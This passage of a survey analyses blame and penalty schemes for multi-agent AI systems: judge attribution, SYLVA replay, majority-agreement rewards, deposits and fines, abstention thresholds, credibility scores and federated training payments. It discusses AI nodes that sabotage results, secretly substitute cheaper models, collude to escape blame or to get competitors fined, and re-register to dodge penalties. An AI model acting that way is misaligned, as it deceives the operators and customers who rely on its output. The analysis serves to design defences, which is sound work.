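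Suppose an operator fines whichever node the judge blames 90, and the judge is right 72.3% of the time. When C destroys the result, C pays 65 on average, and the innocent nodes pay 25 between them. A check that costs 4 and removes a one-in-ten risk of destroying the result saves C about 6.50 in expected fines, so C still has a reason to check. But if the wrong verdicts are split equally between A and B, A loses 12.50 on average each time C destroys A's work.

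A judge can also blame the right node for the wrong reason. On the Magentic-One logs, GPT-4o identified the right agent 54.3% of the time when it read the whole log, but the right step only 4.4% of the time. A fine based on a single verdict like this would be hard to defend if the node's owner appealed. The verdicts may be more useful in bulk, since all three methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures overall. An operator could use such totals to decide which node to replace.

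### Replaying disputed steps

Reading logs also requires access to them, and independent owners often keep their prompts and code secret. Zhao's SYLVA therefore relies on what passes between nodes:

1. The customer puts money in escrow, and each node puts up a deposit.
2. A router chooses a node for each step. A node can decline a task outside its expertise without a fine, and receives 5% of the usual fee for doing so.
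3. Each node signs a record of its output and the exact input it received. The record identifies the input by its *hash*, a short code that would change if the input changed.
4. A verifier checks each output's format and whether its numbers look plausible. It also tests 5% to 10% of steps at random.
5. The customer accepts or rejects the finished result. If the customer accepts it, the nodes receive their fees.
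6. If the customer rejects it, at least three other nodes repeat the disputed steps from the recorded inputs. In the blockchain version, a node is at fault if at least two-thirds of them agree on an output different from its own.
7. The innocent nodes and the nodes that did the replays still get paid. The faulty node pays a fine of 8 to 25 times the fee for a step, and the money goes to the customer's escrow.

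Zhao's invoice for medical equipment shows how replay clears a node of blame when its input was bad. Suppose the converted price is 1,000, the tariff is 10%, and the risk buffer is 5% of the price and tariff together. The tariff node outputs a made-up figure of 40 instead of 100.

| Step | Correct value | Original node's output | Output when others repeat the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency conversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
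| Tariff | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Risk buffer | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Payment | 1,155 | 1,092 | 1,092 |

The last three outputs are all wrong, but only the tariff node's output changes on replay. The buffer node correctly took 5% of 1,040, and the payment node correctly added up the figures it received. A fine based on the correct values would have penalized all three nodes.

In a demonstration with live model calls, one node reported a tax of $115.38 when the correct figure was $134.98. Replay identified that node and cleared the other three. Replay needs less computing than the reruns for marginal credit because the other nodes repeat single steps instead of the whole job.

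In the running example, replay would identify C if the damage went unrepaired. If D restores the result, the customer accepts it and there is no dispute. C then keeps its fee unless the format check or a random test catches it.

### What Zhao's tests measured

Zhao compares SYLVA with a rule that blames the whole chain for every failure. Suppose that rule adds 1 to every node's score after a success and subtracts 1 after a failure. If the other nodes fail with probability F, a node that never makes a mistake gets an average score of

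(1 − F) − F = 1 − 2F.

The accurate node's score is negative if, more than half the time, at least one of its teammates fails. With three teammates that err independently, this happens when each is right less than about 79% of the time. The router will then stop choosing the accurate node.

In Zhao's simulation, 64 agents handled 1,600 invoices in each of five runs. A second test used live calls to a DeepSeek model, with 32 agents and 320 invoices in each of three runs.

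| Measure | Simulation | Live model calls |
|---|---|---|
| False penalties, whole chain blamed | 21.67% | 13.33% |
| False penalties, SYLVA | 2.00% | 1.96% |
| Reduction | 10.8-fold | 6.79-fold |
| Correct invoices, whole chain blamed | 13.7% | 96.1% |
| Correct invoices, SYLVA | 83.4% | 96.7% |

False penalties are penalties on accurate specialists. The share of correct invoices is measured at the end of each run. Blaming the whole chain ruined the simulated market but did little harm in the live test. In the simulation, false penalties pushed the specialists' scores below those of competing general-purpose agents, which were right about 72% of the time at each step. In the live test, the general-purpose agents always missed the required accuracy, so the specialists kept getting work despite the penalties.

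In the live test, the agents' calculations came from a real language model, but the customer's verdict was simulated and the replays used the test program's own expected values for each step. Both tests assumed that the verifier would wrongly flag correct work 2% of the time. SYLVA's false-penalty rates of 2.00% and 1.96% therefore largely reflect that assumption, and the size of the reduction depends on it. Zhao did not compare SYLVA with a language-model judge or a simple vote among nodes.

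The blockchain test used other nodes to settle a dispute, as an open market would have to. It included only one dispute, in which three nodes outvoted a faulty node, whose deposit fell from 2.0 to 1.5 tokens. The test shows that the software can collect a fine, but not how often real nodes would fine the wrong node.

### When replay gives the wrong answer

Replay works best when a step has exactly one right output, as a tariff calculation does. SYLVA's blockchain version compares hashes of the outputs, so two correct programs that differ by one character count as different answers. If C ruins a program and the three replaying nodes each write a different correct version, none of their hashes match and C is not blamed. An operator could compare test results instead of the text, if good tests exist. Zhao has not tried SYLVA on writing software.

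The replaying nodes' mistakes also have to be independent. Suppose each node is wrong 10% of the time, and wrong nodes always give the same wrong answer. With three independent nodes, at least two are wrong in 2.8% of replays, and an innocent node is fined. If all three run on the same model and always fail together, this happens in 10% of replays. An owner who controls C and two of the three replaying nodes can protect C every time, or get a competitor fined.

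Zhao acknowledges that a correct node can also be fined even if every node is honest. When a tariff changes, the first node to learn the new rate gives the correct answer while the others still use the old one. If a customer disputes its work, the others outvote it and it pays the fine. This can continue until at least two of the other nodes update their rules or decline to take part.

Finally, SYLVA depends on the customer to notice failures and report them honestly. Zhao assumes that customers can see whether an auditor or payment system accepts the invoice. Customers may take much longer to notice errors in a research report.

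A customer might also reject good work to collect a fine. In the blockchain version, the fine is 0.50 tokens and the usual fee for a step is 0.02. If three replays cost 0.06, disputing a correct step is profitable only if the other nodes would mistakenly judge it wrong more than 12% of the time. That is unlikely in normal conditions, but quite possible just after a rule change. A customer can also refuse to release the payment after a job. Other providers can then stop working for that customer, which limits the loss to one job, though the loss on a valuable job may still be large.

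### Paying nodes for agreement

When there is no auditor, test or other outside evidence of the right answer, operators can pay nodes according to whether they agree with one another. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (Chen and Golab, 2026) analyses such a rule for true-or-false questions. The majority's answer becomes the official one. Nodes that gave it share a fixed reward, and nodes that disagreed share a fixed penalty. In a tie, no node gains or loses.

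Suppose A, C and three other nodes vote on whether C's replacement is correct. It is wrong, but C and the other three make the same mistake and approve it. If the total reward is 80 and the total penalty is 40, the votes have these results:

| Nodes that reject C's wrong version | Official answer | Each node that rejects it | Each node that approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | – | +16 |
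| 1 | Correct | −40 | +20 |
| 2 | Correct | −20 | +20/3 × 4 = +26.7 |
| 3 | Wrong | +26.7 | −20 |

Here, the majority's verdict on C's version becomes the official answer. If only A dissents, C earns 20 for destroying a correct result, and A loses 40, the whole penalty, for trying to save it. A would have earned 16 by voting with the others, so voting honestly leaves it 56 worse off, however confident it is that they are wrong. Dissent is rewarded only if two more nodes switch their votes, and each has the same reason to wait.

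The rule makes more sense if nodes make mistakes independently. Suppose each of five nodes is right 85% of the time. The majority is then right 97.3% of the time, and a lone dissenter is right only about once in 180 cases. But if all five run on the same model and share its mistakes, the majority is right only 85% of the time. A node that disagrees with a shared mistake is right but still receives the full penalty. This is a serious weakness for AI nodes because, as the debate and prediction-market experiments showed, language models often agree on a wrong answer.

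Chen and Golab do not claim that the rule works in such cases. They assume that most nodes report their own evidence honestly and that the errors in this evidence are independent. The remaining nodes ignore their evidence and give whichever answer seemed more likely beforehand. They exclude collusion, deliberate attacks and gains from outside the system from their model.

Even under these assumptions, the rule can fail to make honest reporting worthwhile. Chen and Golab look for a ratio of reward to penalty that makes honest reporting both profitable and at least as good as ignoring the evidence. Raising the reward doesn't always help, because nodes that ignore the evidence may collect it more often than honest ones. For example, no ratio satisfies both conditions when five of 11 nodes ignore the evidence, honest nodes' evidence is wrong 45% of the time, and both answers are equally likely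 beforehand.

SYLVA's replays also let a majority decide, but they usually start because a customer has rejected the result. Under Chen and Golab's rule, the votes are the only evidence of an error. An operator can add outside evidence by mixing in questions with known answers, as Abernethy and Frongillo suggest for predictions. The difference in reward between right and wrong answers on these questions may have to be large. If one question in ten is a test and A can't tell which, a right answer on a test must earn A over 504 more than a wrong one to outweigh the 56 that A loses by dissenting on each of the other nine.

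## How large should the penalty be, and can it be collected?

To deter a node from destroying a correct result, the penalty must be at least the node's gain divided by the chance of catching it. If the gain is 10 and the operator detects one case in five, the node must stand to lose at least 50. Operators often can't impose a penalty that large, because they can only keep the node's deposit and refuse it future work. Gauntlet, which has paid strangers to help train two language models, gives harmful contributors little or no pay but doesn't fine them.

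### The deterrence condition

Suppose a node gains g by destroying a result, the operator detects the damage with probability p, and detection costs the node L in total. Destruction then earns the node g − pL on average, while leaving the result alone earns it nothing extra. The node has no reason to destroy the result if

L ≥ g/p.

L includes everything the node loses, so if the operator withholds a fee of 5, a fine of 45 completes the 50.

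Operators also penalize honest nodes by mistake. If this happens on 2% of tasks, a penalty of 50 costs an honest node 1 per task on average, and its fee has to cover that as well as its running costs. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a node that behaves well can still lose money. With a false-alarm rate f, an honest node expects to lose fL, so the condition becomes (p − f)L ≥ g. For a gain of 10, this gives:

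| Chance of detection | Penalty needed, no false alarms | Penalty needed, 2% false alarms | Average cost to an honest node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 21 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 50 | 56 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 100 | 125 | 2.50 |
| 5% | 200 | 333 | 6.67 |
| 2% | 500 | no penalty is enough | – |

*OVIG* (2026), a design for verifying paid model training, uses a condition of the same form. It assumes an audit wrongly rejects honest work only 0.5% of the time, which keeps the required deposit small.

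Carelessness is harder to deter than sabotage. A node that skips a check saves 4, but it spoils the result one time in ten, and the operator detects a fifth of those cases. Skipping the check therefore leads to a penalty 2% of the time, which means the penalty has to be at least 200, or 222 allowing for false alarms. The operator would have to charge C 450 each time it detects the damage to make C pay for the full loss of 90 on average.

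### Fines that use up the deposit

Many systems fine a node a fraction of its deposit. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows why this can fail when the node does many jobs. The paper studies providers that run a language model for customers and can save money by secretly running a cheaper one.

Suppose a node deposits 250 and gains 10 each time it destroys a correct result. The operator catches it one time in five and then takes a fifth of its remaining deposit. The first fine is 50, so the expected fine is 10, equal to the gain. After that fine the deposit is 200 and the next fine is 40. The expected fine is now 8, so destroying a result earns the node 2 on average. Each further fine shrinks the deposit and makes destruction more profitable.

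If p is the detection rate, α is the fraction taken and δ is the chance that the node stays for another round, the deposit must be at least

g/(pα) × [1 + δpα/(1 − δ)].

With δ = 0.95, the example requires a deposit of 440 instead of 250. If the operator confiscates the whole deposit rather than a fifth of it, a deposit of 50 is enough. A false alarm then costs an honest node 50 instead of 88, but the node has to deposit another 50 to continue.

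Shang and colleagues applied their model to three services and estimated that constant cheating would raise a provider's income by 1.5% to 8%, although all three pass the single-job test. They assumed δ lies between 0.92 and 0.98, but their own estimates of how often providers leave imply about 0.985 to 0.995, which would make cheating even more profitable. Their remedy adds more frequent audits for suspicious providers, fines that depend on reputation, and deposits providers can withdraw only gradually. In simulations, it cut the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%.

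### How heavy fines silence useful nodes

A node that might be wrong has to weigh the fee for an edit against the possible penalty. If the fee is 5, the penalty is 50 and the operator detects one error in five, editing pays when the node is at least 50% sure it is right. If the operator starts detecting every error but keeps the penalty at 50, the node has to be at least 90% sure. A penalty that suits poor detection can therefore deter useful nodes from editing when detection improves. With every error detected, a node that is right 85% of the time would lose 2.50 per edit on average, even though its edit could raise the expected value of a doubtful result from 45 to 76.5.

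He and colleagues derive the general threshold. If a true claim earns 1 and a false one costs c, a claim with probability q of being true is worth q − c(1 − q) on average. A node should report it only if

q > c/(1 + c).

If the penalty for an error is a quarter of the reward for a true claim, the confidence threshold for making a claim is 20%. If the penalty is half the reward, the threshold is 33%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores question-answering systems with a penalty for errors that is four times the reward for correct answers, so a system should answer only if it is at least 80% sure.

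The penalty also has to reach the node that made the error. He et al. give an example with four true findings to discover. Each finding adds 0.25 to the team's score, and each false claim subtracts 0.0625. One member reports two true findings, a second repeats one of them and adds a false claim, and a third makes three false claims. The team scores 0.25, and team reward gives that amount to every member, including the one with only false claims. The Shapley value gives the first member 0.375, the second 0.063, and the third −0.188.

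He and colleagues then trained groups of Qwen3.5-4B agents to find contradictions that the researchers had planted in software documentation. Precision is the share of reported contradictions that were real, and recall is the share of planted ones that the group found.

| Training of four agents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 33.3% |
| Reward for own success | 5.5% | 12.2% |
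| Team reward | 8.3% | 15.3% |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% |

Only Shapley credit clearly improved both measures, although the group still missed more than 90% of the contradictions. The improvement may not be reliable, since precision fell from 25% to 20% over the first ten steps of a logged training run with the same credit and score.

Other training runs varied the penalty for errors. When each agent earned a reward for true findings and lost nothing for false ones, the number of claims per run rose from 0.8 to 36, and precision fell from 34% to 5%. When agents shared the credit for each finding but still lost nothing for errors, precision fell from 30% to 24%. With Shapley-based credit and a penalty for each error half the size of the reward for a true finding, precision rose from 28% to between 42% and 54%, but the number of claims fell from 3.1 to between 0.8 and 1.8. He and colleagues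 report that this penalty suppressed correct findings too, because the agents were rarely even one-third sure of a claim. A penalty can therefore be too large for weak nodes even if it is smaller than the reward for a true finding.

### Letting nodes decline

A node that isn't confident enough needs a safe alternative to guessing. If it is editing existing work, it can pass the result on unchanged. If it has to produce something new, it needs to be able to decline the job without a penalty.

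Zhao pays nodes 5% of the usual fee for declining to answer. If the system caught every error, answering would be worthwhile only above 89% confidence with a fine of 8 times the fee, and above 96% with a fine of 25 times the fee. But SYLVA also keeps a score that determines which nodes get future work. In Zhao's simulation, a success adds 1 to that score (before an adjustment for price), a proven error subtracts 0.60 and declining adds 0.08. A node that mostly optimizes for future work should therefore answer whenever it is more than 42.5% sure, even when the fines make declining more profitable.

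Paying nodes to decline also lets a node with no useful abilities register, decline every job and collect the 5%. In the blockchain version, Zhao prevents this by capping declined jobs at 40% after a node's first three calls. But the cap can hurt an honest specialist if the system keeps sending it jobs outside its field. And if registration is cheap, an owner can register a new node whenever the old one reaches the cap.

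A larger penalty may not make a language model itself more cautious. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models how confident they must be before they answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested such instructions on 12 versions of small open models and found that the wording affected how often they declined to answer much more than the stakes did. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% should have increased the share further, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept giving wrong answers when the penalty for an error was far larger than the reward for a correct answer.

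The node's owner can apply the threshold outside the model instead. Moon estimated from past answers how likely each new answer was to be right, and released only answers whose estimate was above the threshold. This worked better than the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%. But when Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, they did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75%. An owner facing fines would need to test the node on the kind of work it will do.

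### Withheld fees, deposits and future work

Withheld fees are the easiest penalty to collect, because the operator already has the money. One fee of 5 is only a tenth of the 50 needed, but the operator can hold back the fees for the latest ten tasks. A new node then builds up a deposit from its earnings, with 5k at stake after k tasks. With a one-in-five chance of detection, that deters a gain of up to k, so the node could still profit from sabotage worth 10 during its first nine tasks. Delayed payment also doesn't suit every service. Shang and colleagues assume that providers receive their fee on delivery, because waiting for a possible audit would slow the service.

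A deposit puts the full amount at stake from the first task. Shang and colleagues put the cost of locking up money at no more than 0.02% a day, so an owner who has the money pays at most 0.01 a day to keep a deposit of 50. But one deposit should not cover too many jobs at once, because a node that handles 100 results with a single deposit of 50 could destroy them all, gain 1,000 and lose only the 50. The Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism avoids this by requiring collateral for the worst possible loss on each update, which ties up far more money.

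Under limited liability, a node can lose no more than the amount W it has at stake, so a penalty deters only gains up to pW, where p is the chance of detection. If that chance is one in five, a node with a deposit of 10 and nothing else to lose will accept a bribe of more than 2. To deter a gain of 10, the operator would have to detect every case. The operator can inspect all of that node's work, or give the node only jobs that nobody would pay much to ruin.

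An operator can also threaten to stop giving the node work. If a node has a 95% chance of continuing after each task, it will get 19 more tasks on average. At a profit of 2.63 per task, losing that work would cost the owner about 50, so even an owner who can't afford a deposit would have a reason to protect the result. The customer pays for that profit through higher fees, including to nodes that would have behaved well anyway.

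The threat of a penalty fails if the owner can return under a new name. Zhao reserves 3% to 10% of routing decisions for nodes with little history, which helps honest newcomers but gives a banned owner a way back. An operator can make new names less attractive by paying every newcomer less at first. The total reduction must be at least as large as the penalty an owner would avoid by changing names, and honest newcomers have to accept it too.

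Owners may also split a deposit between several nodes. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) proves that a rule for dividing fines among attackers removes the benefit of one kind of identity-splitting but not of another.

### Reputation as a penalty

Reputation can take influence away from a node that has no money. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start each agent with a credibility score, for example 0.5, and give its answers more or less weight according to that score. After each question, they update the score using

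new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × team reward),

where η sets the speed of learning and the team reward runs from −1 for a bad answer to 1 for a good one. A language-model judge usually estimates each agent's contribution. If η is 0.5, an agent that contributed 0.8 of a wrong answer falls from 0.5 to 0.3, while one that contributed 0.1 falls only to 0.475.

Ebrahimi and colleagues use Shapley values to measure contribution when agents work separately. With these values, the formula as written changes credibility in the wrong direction when a team fails, because it multiplies each agent's contribution by the team reward. In the unrepaired case, C's contribution and the team reward would both be negative, so C's credibility would rise, while A's positive contribution would lower A's credibility. The formula needs contribution scores that measure influence on the answer and can't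 be negative.

In the main experiments, three of the five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. When Qwen2.5 agents messaged randomly chosen partners, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 65% to 75.5% if the coordinator could see credibility scores. Accuracy fell by 7 points for Mistral agents on research questions, although the paper reports gains for every model and task. Majority voting also did better than credibility scores on the mathematics problems, perhaps because the saboteurs sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion.

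On a multiple-choice test, accuracy stayed near 31% as the number of saboteurs rose from one to four, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The system also depended heavily on its judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini as judge with the much weaker Llama 3.2 cut Qwen2.5's accuracy on the mathematics problems by 54%. On 50 programming problems, where even GPT-4o mini judged poorly, the system scored no more than 16%, while a single agent had scored 32% before any discussion.

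A reputation score that falls only after bad work doesn't protect the first victim, and an agent whose score has dropped to 0.1 would gain by returning under a new name with a score of 0.5. A good reputation can also lower the expected penalty for sabotage. *TRUST* (2025), a design for auditing the reasoning of language models, is less likely to fine human auditors for a mistake if their reputation is high. This protects reliable auditors from fines for occasional errors, but an auditor could build a good reputation on minor cases and then cheat on an important one.

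### Payment for training a shared model

Gauntlet shows how a working system pays nodes that can damage a shared model. Lidin and colleagues combine the measured change in the model's error with other checks into a score, and divide the reward in proportion to

(node's score − lowest score)².

If four nodes score 2, 1, −2 and −3, their shares of the reward are about 60%, 38%, 2% and 0%. Without the worst node, the node that scored −2 would have been last and earned nothing, so its owner could gain by registering an even worse node if registration is cheap enough. Squaring the scores does discourage owners from splitting good work between many weak nodes, because one high score earns more than several low ones.

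Gauntlet requires deposits from the validators that measure the updates, and it can penalize validators for dishonesty. It doesn't fine contributors for harmful updates, perhaps partly because the measurements are noisy. A node's score varied greatly from round to round, and validators in the first run could test only five nodes per round. A fine based on one bad measurement would often penalize honest contributors, so Gauntlet builds up a ranking over many rounds.

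The system relies mainly on keeping bad updates out of the model. In the first run, only the 15 highest-scoring nodes could change it. When Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round, and the system included updates from 16.9 of them. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, so open participation didn't ruin it. Neither run included a comparison without the payment rule, so it isn't clear how much the rewards contributed.

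An honest node whose update is rejected loses what it spent on computing, but a saboteur who submits random numbers spends almost nothing, so losing the payment is hardly a penalty. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one bad update could get through before the node's score falls. They scale the updates so that no single node can dominate the result, which limits the damage but doesn't charge the saboteur for it.

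Other designs impose fines for different kinds of misconduct. *SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a blockchain to ensure that contributors to a shared model receive the rewards they were promised. One version fines the coordinator for recording false rewards and fines participants for making false complaints. The bounty for reporting a cheating coordinator must exceed the cost of filing the complaint, so that participants have a reason to file one. SettleFL can handle 800 participants and records the rewards for 50 rounds for about 4 dollars. But it takes the value of each contribution as given, so if the coordinator overvalues a harmful update, SettleFL still ensures that the node that submitted it is paid.

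*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) proposes taking 10% to 30% of a participant's deposit for faults that others can prove, such as an invalid proof or a failure that stops the round. The quality of past contributions only multiplies pay by 0.8 to 1.2. OVIG withholds the whole payment and takes some or all of the deposit, but only if repeating the training shows that the provider didn't follow the instructions.

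| Design | What leads to a fine | What happens after a harmful update |
|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | Dishonest or faulty validation | Little or no pay |
| SettleFL | False reward records and false complaints | Depends on the coordinator's evaluation |
| *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* | Provable faults in following the protocol | Slightly lower pay |
| OVIG | Training that differs from the instructions | Full pay if the provider followed the instructions |

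If nodes are fined only for provable faults, honest nodes are rarely fined by mistake and can afford to take part. But a node that follows every step of the protocol can still train on bad data and make the shared model worse without being fined.
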